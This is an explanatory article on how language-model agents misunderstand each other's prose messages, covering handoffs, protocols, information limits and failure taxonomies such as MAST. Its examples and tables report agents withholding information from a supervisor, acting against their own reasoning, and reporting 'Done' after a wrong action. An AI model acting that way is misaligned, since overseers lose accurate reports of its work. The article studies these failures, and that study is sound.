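# Misunderstanding between language-model agents that message each other in natural language

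## How language-model agents exchange messages and what counts as a misunderstanding

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents that work on a task by exchanging messages or documents. Researchers have built such systems since the 1990s, at first with hand-written rules and formal message languages. Today most of them run on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the agents usually write to each other in ordinary prose. One agent sends a sentence such as "check the totals in the third table", and another reads it and acts. This works only to the extent that the second agent understands the sentence as the first one meant it. Here, an agent's meaning is the task that its instructions and context call for, and the receiver's understanding is the task that it goes on to pursue.

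### Agents, context and handoffs

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a program that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts in pursuit of an objective. In a language-model agent, the model makes the decisions based on written instructions. It acts by sending messages or calling tools, which are functions that, for example, query a database or edit a file. At each step the model receives text containing its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tool calls. This text occupies the model's context window, which has a maximum length. A fact that is neither in the window nor learned during training does not affect the model's next step unless the agent looks it up.

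In many systems one agent, the orchestrator, splits up the job, gives the pieces to other agents and assembles their results. In a handoff, one agent passes unfinished work to another with a message or a document, and the receiver usually does not see the full earlier context. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, when a Claude agent starts a helper, or subagent, the subagent's context window begins with its own instructions and none of the parent's conversation. The parent passes down only the text of its request, so developers have to make sure the request includes any relevant file paths, error messages or earlier decisions. The parent receives only the subagent's final message, which it may condense again before answering the user.

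This isolation is deliberate, since it lets a research subagent read dozens of files without filling the main agent's context window. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* compares subagents to browser tabs opened for side questions. Isolation is only the default, however, and Anthropic's toolkit also has a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the conversation. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes a toolkit in which the new agent sees the whole previous conversation unless the developer sets a filter. One of the ready-made filters removes every tool call, and with them much of the evidence behind the earlier agent's decisions.

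Agents are even more separated when they belong to different companies. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, published in April 2025, lets one firm's agent delegate work to another firm's. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the sender cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan.

### Five points at which a message can fail

In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) describe a sender that writes a message with a task in mind and a receiver that reconstructs a task from the message, then acts on it. An interpretation error occurs when the reconstructed task differs from the intended one, and an execution error occurs when the receiver has the right task but does it badly. If the message is "Who designed this building?", answering with a profession is an interpretation error, while naming the wrong person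 is an execution error. The paper defines risk as the probability that a given receiver reconstructs the wrong task.

Classifying the failures recorded in real systems requires a slightly finer division, with five points of failure. The sender can omit something or word the message unclearly. The receiver can misread the message, read it correctly but not use it, or understand it but carry it out badly.

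All five use the same invented example. A planner agent is preparing a software release, and its context holds several facts from a long exchange with an engineer. "Old" accounts are those with no login for 90 days. The data agent should switch them off, not delete them, because auditors may want to inspect them. Two of these accounts must stay because a payment partner needs them for its year-end check. The planner then writes to the data agent, which can change the customer database but has not seen the exchange: "Remove the old test accounts before the release if that is likely to be safe."

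The message doesn't mention the payment partner. The data agent may search the database for anything that depends on the accounts, find nothing, judge the removal safe and switch off all of them, including the two. No reader could infer the missing fact from the message.

The wording is also ambiguous. "Old" has no threshold, and "remove" could mean switching off or deleting. "Before the release" may set a deadline, or mean that the release must wait until the accounts are gone. "Likely to be safe" leaves open how likely, safe for whom, and whether the data agent should decide for itself or report back first. This ambiguity is not yet a misunderstanding, because the data agent may still choose the intended reading or ask. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, a synthesis of research from nine fields,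 treats ambiguity as a property of the message.

Suppose instead that the data agent takes "remove" to mean delete, and deletes. This is a misunderstanding in the strict sense, because the receiver's interpretation differs from what the sender meant. Abbaschian adds that the difference counts only if it would lead the receiver to a different action, commitment or conclusion. If the data agent had taken "old" to mean 100 days instead of 90, and no account fell between the two, the misreading would not have changed what it did. An agent can also misread what kind of request a message makes. If the planner wanted an opinion on safety before anything happened, it was in effect asking a question, and a data agent that starts deleting has mistaken the question for an order. An agent that understands the request but declines it is disagreeing, which the definition does not cover.

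When an agent understands a message but fails to use it, the trace (the recorded log of messages and actions) contains a correct reading followed by an action that contradicts it. For example, the data agent writes in its plan that it will switch off dormant accounts after a safety check. Twenty steps later, with its context window full of query results, it runs a clean-up script without making the check. In an execution error, the agent makes the check and intends to switch off dormant accounts, but its query compares the wrong date column and disables accounts that people used yesterday.

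Any of these can end in the same reply, "Done, old test accounts removed." The planner cannot tell from that reply what happened, and a person reading the trace may not be able to either, unless the data agent wrote down its interpretation of the message before it acted. The right fix depends on the cause, because a fuller message would have saved the payment partner's accounts, but no change of wording would have corrected the date column.

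### Common ground and repair in conversation

People use sentences as loose as the planner's all the time and mostly understand each other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain this through common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that both parties take to be shared. Speakers add to it piece by piece, in a process called grounding. In one example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", and answers no only after he says "yeah". On this account, Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara showed that she understood it. A contribution to a conversation therefore has two phases. The speaker presents an utterance, and the hearer then gives evidence of having understood it.

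A hearer may not notice that someone spoke, may notice without catching the words, or may catch the words and miss what the speaker meant. Software that delivers text between agents normally prevents the first two failures, leaving the third, which is misunderstanding in the strict sense.

Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence of understanding, such as an "uh huh", continued attention, or a next turn that fits, rather than only waiting for signs of trouble. When exact wording matters, they repeat it. Callers to British directory enquiries, for example, read the telephone number back over 70% of the time. How much evidence people want depends on the stakes, since they aim for understanding "sufficient for current purposes". If the evidence suggests a problem, one of them repairs it by rewording, asking or correcting. Dingemanse and colleagues (2015), whom Abbaschian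 cites, found across twelve languages that speakers begin a repair about once every 1.4 minutes on average. Trouble in understanding is thus ordinary in human talk, and people keep most of it harmless by correcting it quickly and with little effort.

How hard it is to correct a misunderstanding depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight features that help or hinder grounding, and by their account email has only two of them. The reader can reread the message, and the writer can revise it before sending. The parties cannot see or hear each other, and the reader cannot interrupt. This makes it much harder for the other party to repair a misunderstanding, and because faults "tend to snowball", a late repair has more to undo. Messages between agents resemble email in most of these respects. Some systems let the receiver ask for clarification, but the receiver has to stop and ask. A fitting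 reply is probably also weaker evidence of understanding from a language model than from a person, because a model can produce one for almost any input. For example, "Done" is a fitting reply to the planner whether the other agent deleted something or switched it off.

### Why an undetected misunderstanding does more harm

Abbaschian sorts misunderstandings into those that nobody detects, those that someone detects but fails to resolve, and those that the parties detect and resolve. If the data agent asks "delete or switch off?", the loose wording adds one message to the exchange. If it instead deletes the accounts and reports success, repair never starts because neither party has a reason to start it. The planner tells the engineer that the step is complete, the release goes ahead, and each later decision is based on a false record.

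Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*. A policy agent tells another agent to "flag high-risk cases", meaning any case that is concerning, but the second agent flags only severe ones. Both act as though they are enforcing the same policy, and the difference goes unnoticed until a threat gets through.

The size of a misreading is a poor guide to whether anyone will notice it. If a data agent deleted every account in the database, someone would notice within minutes, but the loss of the payment partner's two accounts might not be discovered until the end of the year. Abbaschian points out that investigators mostly learn of a misunderstanding because someone later corrects or questions it, so they have the least evidence about the misunderstandings nobody notices, which are probably the ones that matter most.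 Counts that rely on visible corrections will also tend to be too low.

### What a protocol fixes and what English leaves open

A protocol is a set of rules that both parties adopt before exchanging anything. It can fix the form of a message, the order of turns, what happens after an error, and what the message means. A2A has strict rules for form, order and errors. In Ghumare's account, a message consists of parts that hold text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. A task passes through named states, such as "input required", in which work waits for more from the sender. A sender that writes to a finished task gets a specific error. But the request in the sample code is in English, "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls", and the states and error names don't specify whether toll roads are forbidden or only undesirable.

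Yuan and colleagues compared 18 agent protocols and found that most handle delivery and message format well but do little to help agents clarify a request or check that they share an interpretation. They credited only A2A and two lesser-known protocols, Agora and PXP, with explicit support for clarification. These ratings are their own judgements, based mainly on the specifications and not on tests of running systems. They give the example of the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent would ask which Springfield, but a typical protocol delivers the sentence intact, confirms that it is well formed, and has no step that would raise the question.

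On its own, English has a grammar and a large shared vocabulary, which fix a message's form loosely and its meaning fairly well. It has no rules about whose turn it is or what a request must contain, and it doesn't require a reader to report doubts. In practice, developers often put English sentences inside a formal envelope, so the dispute is mainly about what goes in the envelope.

Natural language has several advantages for messages between agents. Models trained on largely overlapping text share a vocabulary, so two agents can start work without anyone first agreeing on field names and definitions. The formal agent languages of the 1990s needed hand-built vocabularies, which Yuan and colleagues say made the languages too rigid for open-ended settings. Agents can also use prose to express things no designer foresaw, such as an exception for a payment partner's year-end check, and people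 can read the messages. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of systems whose models exchange internal numerical states instead of words, counts readability as the one decisive advantage natural language still has, and says it matters wherever humans have to oversee the work.

The same survey lists padding as a drawback, along with loss of meaning when sender and receiver differ in background knowledge, role or terminology. Schoenegger and colleagues note that even agents built on the same base model may come to apply a term differently after further training, under different instructions, or when their developers update them separately. Yang and colleagues regard a prose handoff as less stable than a typed interface, in which software checks each field. A program that receives a malformed field stops with an error, but a language model that receives a loose sentence will usually carry on with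 something sensible, so two agents can proceed on different readings with nothing in their output to show it. Typed fields have a similar weakness, since two agents can enter "high" in a field named "risk" but apply different standards. The weight of the objection to prose depends on how often agents in working systems act on different readings and how often the misunderstanding is caught in time.

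## What theory says a message must contain

Two agents can interpret every sentence exactly as its writer meant it and still fail because the message leaves out information needed for the decision. Information theory can be used to work out, before any model reads a message, what it must contain for a given task. If a message falls below this minimum, better reading cannot make up for what is missing.

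Any message that an agent computes from its context can hold at most as much information about the answer as the context did. Tran and Kiela (2026) derive this limit in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* from a standard theorem, the data processing inequality.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) separates three requirements for an effective message. Sufficiency means that the format preserves the information the decision needs. Selection means that the sender finds and sends the relevant evidence. Utilisation means that the receiver correctly uses what it receives. In the software-release example, the planner that left out the payment partner failed at selection, and the data agent that lost track of the safety check failed at utilisation. A request form with no field for exceptions would fail at sufficiency.

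### Reporting loss and the connector example

Agents often send each other conclusions, such as "probably compatible" or "80% likely to match", instead of evidence. To measure how much this worsens predictions, Chu and Shen consider several agents with private evidence about a yes-or-no outcome and a reader that must state a probability for it. They score the reader by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The loss is zero for a reader that was certain and right, log 2 (about 0.69) for one that said 50%, and large for one that was nearly certain and wrong.

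Reporting loss is the extra expected log loss when the reader has only the agents' probabilities and not the evidence behind them:

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)

Here Y is the outcome, S is what all the agents know, U is their private evidence and P is the list of their probabilities. H is the remaining uncertainty about Y, which equals the lowest expected log loss any reader could achieve. The formula assumes each agent reports exactly the probability its evidence supports, so any loss comes from the format and not from a sender's arithmetic errors.

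Suppose a customer orders a connector of type A or B, a warehouse delivers type A or B, and all four combinations are equally likely. One agent knows the type ordered, another knows the type delivered, and each tells a reader the probability that the two match. Knowing only one type doesn't change that probability, so both agents correctly report 50% in all four cases. The reader learns nothing from these reports and can only answer 50% itself, at an expected loss of log 2. If the agents had reported the types instead, the reader would know the answer and its loss would be zero. The reporting loss is therefore log 2, which equals the reader's initial uncertainty about the match.

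Two agents that report the same confidence have not necessarily combined what they know. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) gives an example in which two people each flip a coin in private and try to predict whether the coins differ. Both announce 50%, so they agree at once, although they would have known the answer if they had shared their results. Agreement can also require little communication. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson) proves that two rational agents who start from the same assumptions can come within ε of each other's estimate by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows.

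Probabilities do suffice for some kinds of evidence. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that agreement pools the evidence when each agent's observations are independent of the others' once the outcome is fixed. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) reaches a similar result for evidence with diminishing returns. Sensor readings are a typical case. In Chu and Shen's monitoring task, three agents each have a private reading that is right 70% of the time, and all three see a shared inspection. Suppose the inspection is right 75% of the time, and both it and all three sensors indicate a fault. Each agent's odds of a fault are then 7 to 1. Multiplying them gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 for each of the two extra counts gives the correct odds of about 38 to 1. With this correction, the probabilities reported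 by two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen gave the exact answer in all 32 patterns of readings.

Reporting probabilities did worse on a compatibility task, which adds capacity and temperature to the connector type. It led to 44 correct answers out of 60, against 60 out of 60 when software forwarded the specifications. Both Qwen models had computed their own probabilities exactly, so the 16 errors came from the format. Chu and Shen also built nine versions of a sensor task, with reporting losses from zero to log 2. For the larger Qwen, the measured penalty was within 0.02 of the formula's prediction in all nine. The smaller Qwen's penalty was further from the prediction because that model made mistakes in estimating probabilities and in reading the full evidence.

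*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows that a longer exchange of probabilities can recover more. In its model, the chance of "yes" starts at 50%. Alice's first piece of evidence moves it up or down by 20 points. Bob's evidence decides whether it moves a further 15 points in the same direction or the opposite one, and Alice's second piece does the same for a final 10 points. Suppose the chance rises to 70%, then falls to 55% and then 45%, so that the best answer is "no". If the two exchange exact probabilities, they arrive at 45%. If they exchange only their preferred answers, Alice says "yes", Bob at 55% also says "yes", and Alice repeats it because she cannot tell whether Bob is at 55% or 85%. Exchanging only answers leads to the wrong decision in a quarter of cases. Exchanging probabilities works because every combination of evidence produces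 a different number, so the agents can work out the evidence from the number. They cannot do this in the connector example, where the probability is 50% regardless of the evidence.

Real models are less exact than the theory assumes. Shi and colleagues had pairs of agents solve small mazes in which each agent saw half the cells. For three of four OpenAI models, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves. Success at least doubled when the researchers corrected the probabilities with a formula fitted to earlier mazes. But for one model, a crude rule against moving up or left did about as well as the correction, because 97% of correct moves went down or right.

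Replacing "likely to be safe" with "90% safe" in the planner's message would remove one ambiguity, but the message would still omit the payment partner.

### Why it helps to ask first

A sender often does not know which of its facts the receiver needs. In Chu and Shen's lookup example, one agent has a manual that marks each of K error codes "service" or "no service", and another agent knows which code has come up. If the manual holder has to write first, it must send on the order of K bits, because the other agent might need any entry. If the other agent writes first, it can identify the code in about log₂ K bits, and the manual holder can answer with one more. With 1,024 codes, this takes about eleven bits instead of roughly a thousand. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, presents this as a standard problem called INDEX, in which the number of bits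 needed for one-way communication stays proportional to K even when the sender may randomise and sometimes be wrong.

Chu and Shen tested this with manuals of 16 and 64 entries and a limit of 64 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. When software sent as many entries as would fit without knowing the code, both Qwen models answered 74 of 100 cases correctly. The entries sent included the needed one in only 29 cases, so most of the correct answers were informed guesses. When the other agent sent the code first, both models answered all 100 correctly. When everyone could see the code from the start, asking did not improve the score, which was 100 with either method. When a model chose the entries without knowing the code, the results were slightly worse than with the software's fixed rule, at 66 and 69 correct, partly because the models sent fewer entries than the limit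 allowed.

The advantage of asking first depended on how compactly the message was written. A 64-entry manual takes 460 tokens written entry by entry but about 30 packed into hexadecimal digits. In the packed form the whole table fits, and asking first no longer helps. English prose is near the long end of this range, so asking first probably helps more when agents write in prose. It also takes more computation. In the 64-token test, the larger Qwen used about 12,200 tokens of computation per case when it asked first, compared with 4,700 when it sent the message without asking. A question helps only if the answer would change the message, which Yang and colleagues prove for questions about who the receiver is.

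Some tasks need several exchanges. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) studies idealised language models that each hold part of the input. If all of them see the question, looking up one entry in a table takes a fixed amount of communication, however large the table is. A question such as "Who is the friend of Ben's boss?" is harder, because one agent may know who the boss is and another who the boss's friend is. The communication required grows in proportion to the number of such steps. An agent that writes its whole handoff before anyone has identified the boss cannot know which friend to mention.

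### Complete messages that the receiver fails to use

With a limit of 256 tokens, the full hexadecimal table of 1,024 entries fits into one message. The larger Qwen received the table and the code and still answered 3 of 25 cases incorrectly. When Chu and Shen repeated the test with identical prompts but raised the model's reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it answered all 25 correctly. Three errors are few, but they show that a model can answer incorrectly even when the message contains everything it needs.

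Google's Gemma, from a different model family, had trouble earlier in the exchange. The agent that knew the error code left it out in 32 of 50 cases, nearly always by sending an empty message that still passed the format check. Asking first therefore gave 35 correct answers out of 50, no better than the 37 from blind sending. In the 16 cases where both the code and the right entry reached the reader, every answer was correct. The smaller Qwen occasionally made the same omission, which accounted for all 18 of its errors when its agents took turns. In 17 of those 18, the reader answered a question it had never received with a probability of exactly 0 or 100%. These failures are silent, meaning they give no immediate error signal.

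A maze result from Shi and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of mazes when given the whole map. When two copies each had half the map and passed on their full written responses, their success rate was close to zero, lower than when they passed on only corrected probabilities. However, the responses may not have described the cells the other copy was missing, so the failure may be due to the sender as much as the reader.

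In Chu and Shen's main tests, the agents picked facts by number and software copied the values, as in "E017=1", instead of the agents writing prose to each other, so ambiguous wording could not cause errors. The tasks are synthetic, with probabilities known in advance, and the models are small or mid-sized open ones, far weaker than the best systems of late 2026. The information limits apply to any model, but a stronger model may well avoid leaving out the question. As a next step, Chu and Shen suggest HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions in which the agents have to pool their facts to find the right option (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025, *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*).

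### When a local view cannot settle the right action

In all these tasks, the team's members together held the answer. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, asks when an agent has enough information to act on. The agent can be certain of acting correctly if some action is right in every state of the world where it would have seen and been told the same things. Without such an action, no amount of reasoning can guarantee a correct choice.

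The data agent's database looks the same whether or not a payment partner needs two of the accounts. If the job is to switch off every account that nobody needs, the correct action differs between the two cases, and the agent cannot tell which action is correct. If the agent may also wait and ask, it has an action that is acceptable in both cases. When k states look alike and each requires a different action, no agent can guarantee a success rate above 1/k, even by choosing at random.

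Heng also proves that agents who only talk among themselves cannot learn anything that their combined observations did not already contain. Adding a reviewer or another round of discussion helps only if it gets a fact to the agent that needs it, or if someone makes a new observation. The planner knew about the payment partner, so by this test its team failed to communicate.

In one experiment, a model read a log of 60 revisions and had to name the current version. With the last event visible, it solved 40 of 40 tasks. With that event hidden, three versions were possible, and it solved between 12 and 17, whether it reasoned for longer, worked as a planner and a verifier, or took a majority vote. Adding one sentence that stated the current version brought the score back to 40. Heng designed the tasks so that the theorem would apply, so the results don't measure how often agents meet such gaps.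 The theorem also concerns guarantees rather than average performance. If only one database in a hundred had such a payment partner, an agent that ignored the possibility would usually be right. But ignoring it can fail, as a repeat on Anthropic's models shows. In 76 of 80 tasks, the smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, named the version that preceded the hidden event.

A team can also fail when its members' views are each acceptable but do not fit together. Suppose one agent converts a beam's length from metres to millimetres, a second converts it to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, and a third converts it back to metres. Each step looks plausible, but one metre comes back as 1.016 metres. Comparing agents two at a time is sure to catch such conflicts only if the links between them form a tree, such as a chain or a hub with spokes. If the links form a loop, someone has to check the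 whole loop.

Some limits apply to a team as a whole, so agents can break them together even when each agent's decision is valid on its own. For example, two agents sharing a budget of 10 can each properly decide to spend 6. Heng tested this on teams that had 20 commands to share. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, and teams that could see the running total exceeded it in four of five. Teams stopped exceeding the limit when software refused the twenty-first command. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but the agents that could see the total already had the relevant information, so a more complete message would not have been enough.

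## Failure taxonomies built from records of agent teams

Tasks with a known answer, such as the connector and the error codes, show how a team fails when someone has designed the gap in its information. They cannot show how often such gaps arise when agents write software or operate apps. To find out, researchers read traces of ordinary runs, define the types of failure they see, and count them. The result is a failure taxonomy. Several later studies rely on MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*

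### How the researchers built MAST

Six experts read 150 traces without a fixed list of failures to look for. They noted what went wrong in each, compared their notes across traces, and grouped similar problems under provisional names. Annotators then labelled the same traces separately, discussed where they differed and rewrote the definitions. By the end their agreement had reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

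κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

A sample of 150 traces is enough to define failure types but small for comparing systems. The researchers therefore gave a language model the definitions and some worked examples, and had it label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Two of these, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. On traces that experts had also labelled, the model's kappa with the experts was 0.77. It was right in 94% of its yes-or-no judgements, but most failure types are absent from most traces, so a model that always answered "absent" would also score well. It missed about 23% of the failures the experts had labelled.

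An earlier workshop paper from the same project, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, used four annotators and five systems to identify 18 failure types in four categories, including "specification ambiguities and misalignment". The later taxonomy has 14 types in three categories, and none of them is named for ambiguity.

### What the failure types cover

The three categories are system design, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. The table lists the failure types most relevant to messages, with their percentages from the third version of the paper.

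| Failure type | Category | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | System design | An agent breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| Disobeying the role specification | System design | An agent steps outside its assigned role, and may act as if it were another agent | 1.5% |
| Loss of conversation history | System design | Recent context drops out and the agent returns to an earlier point in the exchange | 2.8% |
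| Conversation reset | Inter-agent | A dialogue starts again for no good reason, and progress may be lost | 2.2% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | Inter-agent | An agent has unclear or incomplete information and goes ahead without asking | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | Inter-agent | An agent drifts away from the objective | 7.4% |
| Information withholding | Inter-agent | An agent doesn't share something that could change another agent's decision | 0.85% |
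| Ignored other agent's input | Inter-agent | An agent disregards, or barely considers, what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | Inter-agent | An agent's action does not follow from its own reasoning | 13.2% |

The other two system-design types are needless repetition of steps (15.7%) and failure to recognise when to stop (12.4%). The verification category (23.5%) covers runs that end too early and checks that agents skip, leave incomplete or get wrong.

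In one case, a supervisor agent tells a phone agent to log in to an app with an email address as the user name. The phone agent reads in the app's documentation that the user name must be a phone number, but it tries the email address anyway without telling the supervisor. The login fails, and after several more attempts the task fails too. Cemri and colleagues use the case to illustrate information withholding, and they note that the supervisor also failed to ask for clarification. The case could equally count as a reasoning–action mismatch, since the phone agent read the correct rule and then acted against it.

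MAST has no type for a misread message. Three of its types relate to some of the five points at which a message can fail. Withholding matches omission by the sender, failure to ask often follows from loose wording, and ignored input matches a message that the receiver read but didn't use. When a receiver misunderstands the task and competently does the wrong one, annotators have to label the failure as a broken specification, derailment or something else. In one of the paper's examples, ChatDev was asked to write a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, but its game takes pairs of coordinates. The paper labels this as disobeying the task specification, a label that applies whether an agent misread the requirement, forgot it, or never received it from the previous agent.

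### What the percentages count

The 14 percentages add up to about 100, so they are shares of all the failure labels, although people often read figures like these as failure rates. The 0.85% for withheld information is not the share of runs in which agents withheld information, since a single run can carry several labels, or none. If developers eliminated every verification failure, the inter-agent share would rise from 32% to 42% even though agents communicated as before.

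At least 38% of the 1,642 runs in the MAST data have one or more inter-agent labels. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), who reused the data in *ToMAS*, counted 632 such runs in a first inventory that left out some of the MetaGPT runs.

The inter-agent category accounts for 32.35% of labels, but its largest part, reasoning–action mismatch (13.2 points), concerns a single agent whose actions don't match its reasoning. The remaining 19.15 points include 14.2 for derailment and failure to ask, but only 2.75 for withheld information and ignored input. On these figures, agents carrying on when they should ask is a more common problem than agents withholding information.

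I would not lean on the small numbers, though, because the boundaries between types are loose.

 

In one of the paper's examples of reasoning–action mismatch, an agent finds something and does not pass it on, which fits the definition of withholding equally well. Moving a few such cases from mismatch (13.2%) to withholding (0.85%) would noticeably change withholding's share. Earlier versions of the paper also gave different figures. In one, the inter-agent category was 36.94% and failure to ask was 11.65%, compared with 6.8% for failure to ask in the third version.

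*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* also covers old models: GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, with many of the runs using GPT-4o. Models of late 2026 are far more capable, and the mix of failures has probably shifted. Repeated steps and missed stopping points seem more likely to have declined than omissions in a handoff, because a better model still does not receive what the sender left out. The MAST data cannot confirm this.

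### A taxonomy of failed debates

A newer taxonomy does have a label for agents that interpret something differently. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which several agents answer the same question separately, read each other's answers, reasoning and stated confidence, and may then revise their own answers. Most debates ran for five rounds or fewer. The questions came from eight datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming, and the agents were open-weight models from Llama 3.2 3B up to GPT-OSS-120B. Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The taxonomy is based on the 3,211 of those that lasted more than one round.

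Language models did most of the sorting. One summarised each failed debate and proposed short descriptions of what had gone wrong, and the researchers grouped these under six broad labels and a few dozen narrower ones. A debate can carry several labels. To check the taxonomy, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates, first in their own words and then using the taxonomy. About 93% of the errors they described in their own words fitted one of the narrower labels.

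Misunderstanding between agents was rare by this count:

| Label | Failed debates | Share of 3,211 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to recover from or correct an error | 3,046 | 94.9% |
| Flawed consensus or decision | 2,677 | 83.4% |
| Any failure of communication or deliberation | 456 | 14.2% |
| Agents misinterpret the question | 351 | 10.9% |
| Agents work from different interpretations | 98 | 3.1% |
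| Poor information sharing | 29 | 0.9% |

These percentages, unlike MAST's, are shares of failed runs.

Much of the reason for the low counts is the setting. In a debate, every agent has the question and, from the second round on, sees the others' reasoning. Agents therefore have little to withhold, and all of them can see when their interpretations differ. Pitre and colleagues found that interpretation mismatches were among the easier errors to correct before the final round, as Clark and Brennan's account of grounding would predict when each party can see how the others understood the question. A subagent that receives one paragraph and returns one paragraph can't see how other agents understood the task. The researchers say that their debates do not fully capture software-development agents or long jobs in which agents interact through files and tools.

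The narrow label for poor sharing covers only cases that fall outside two other categories, which also include some missing information. In another 300 debates, agents ignored or did not share a tool result or piece of evidence, and 393 debates had a problem with roles or access, which includes agents lacking information because of how the system divided the work.

The 94.9% calls for caution too, because a very high count was likely from the start. A debate that lasts several rounds and ends with the wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to correct something. The labelling model was also instructed to describe failed corrections and given "failed recovery" as an example label.

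### The same errors in runs that succeeded

A taxonomy built only from failed runs cannot show whether an error matters, because that depends on how often the error also occurs in successful runs. Even if 90% of failed runs contain an error, it may be just as common in successful ones. Pitre and colleagues partly addressed this by having a model list the errors in 500 successful debates without telling it the outcomes. The model found at least one error in 91.2% of the debates, and an average of 2.4 errors per debate.

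| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Communication | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Premature consensus (one kind of consensus error) | 20% | 71% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, so finding one in a failed debate does little to explain why it failed. Communication errors were almost twice as common in successful debates. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to minor problems, such as weakly challenged reasoning, that were recorded under the instructions for successful debates but not under those for failed ones, so it doesn't show that poor communication helps.

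That difference in instructions affects every row. The model that labelled the failures was told they were failures and looked for an explanation, while the model that labelled the successes was not told the outcome. The same quick agreement between agents looks premature in hindsight if their answer was wrong and efficient if it was right.

Another part of the same paper suggests that hindsight accounts for much of the gap. To train an early-warning system, the researchers assembled 152 pairs of debates, each pair on the same question, with one debate ending correctly and the other incorrectly. A model labelled all 304 debates without seeing the outcome or the reference answer. It found premature consensus in 134, split nearly evenly between correct and incorrect debates, so the earlier gap between 20% and 71% almost disappeared. Hindsight may not explain the whole difference, because the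 definition was somewhat stricter than before and pairing by question removed the effect of hard questions.

The researchers also changed one factor at a time and reran the same questions, which gives stronger evidence about causes. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, giving the debating agents access to retrieved evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect.

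The same objection applies to MAST, whose data also include successful runs with labelled failures. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a later study of agents that consult a stronger model, applied MAST to more than 1,600 failed runs but to none of the successful ones. It correctly states that the labels describe the mix of remaining failures and do not identify their causes.

### How far to trust labels from a model

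All the large counts rely on a language model to label the failures. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tested this kind of labelling on single models solving maths problems in eleven languages. The study focused on failures in which a model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it, which is close to MAST's reasoning–action mismatch. A labelling model and native speakers judged the same 179 solutions. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (kappa 0.93) but hardly at all on whether the failure was of this type (kappa 0.09).

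The concept was usable, since a second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.66. The labelling model's low agreement came mostly from its instructions. When Beesetty gave the same model the exact wording that the people had received, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. A taxonomy's percentages may therefore depend heavily on a prompt that few readers will look at.

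The share of failures assigned to each type can also depend on the order in which the types are tested. Half of the failures in the maths study showed evidence of more than one type, and the software assigned each failure to the first type that matched. The share of "noticed and dropped" failures ranged from 26% to 76%, depending on which type the software tested first. MAST avoids this problem by allowing several labels per run. But a labelling model still has to decide whether the phone agent's silence is one failure or three, and that decision changes the shares.

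Labels for information flow may be more reliable than labels for reasoning. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two language models labelled 360 runs and agreed well on the main information-flow labels. They gave the same answer 80% of the time on whether an agent had reasoned wrongly from its evidence, but kappa was only 0.17 because chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement. Deciding whether an agent combined its facts badly is more subjective than checking whether a fact appears in a message.

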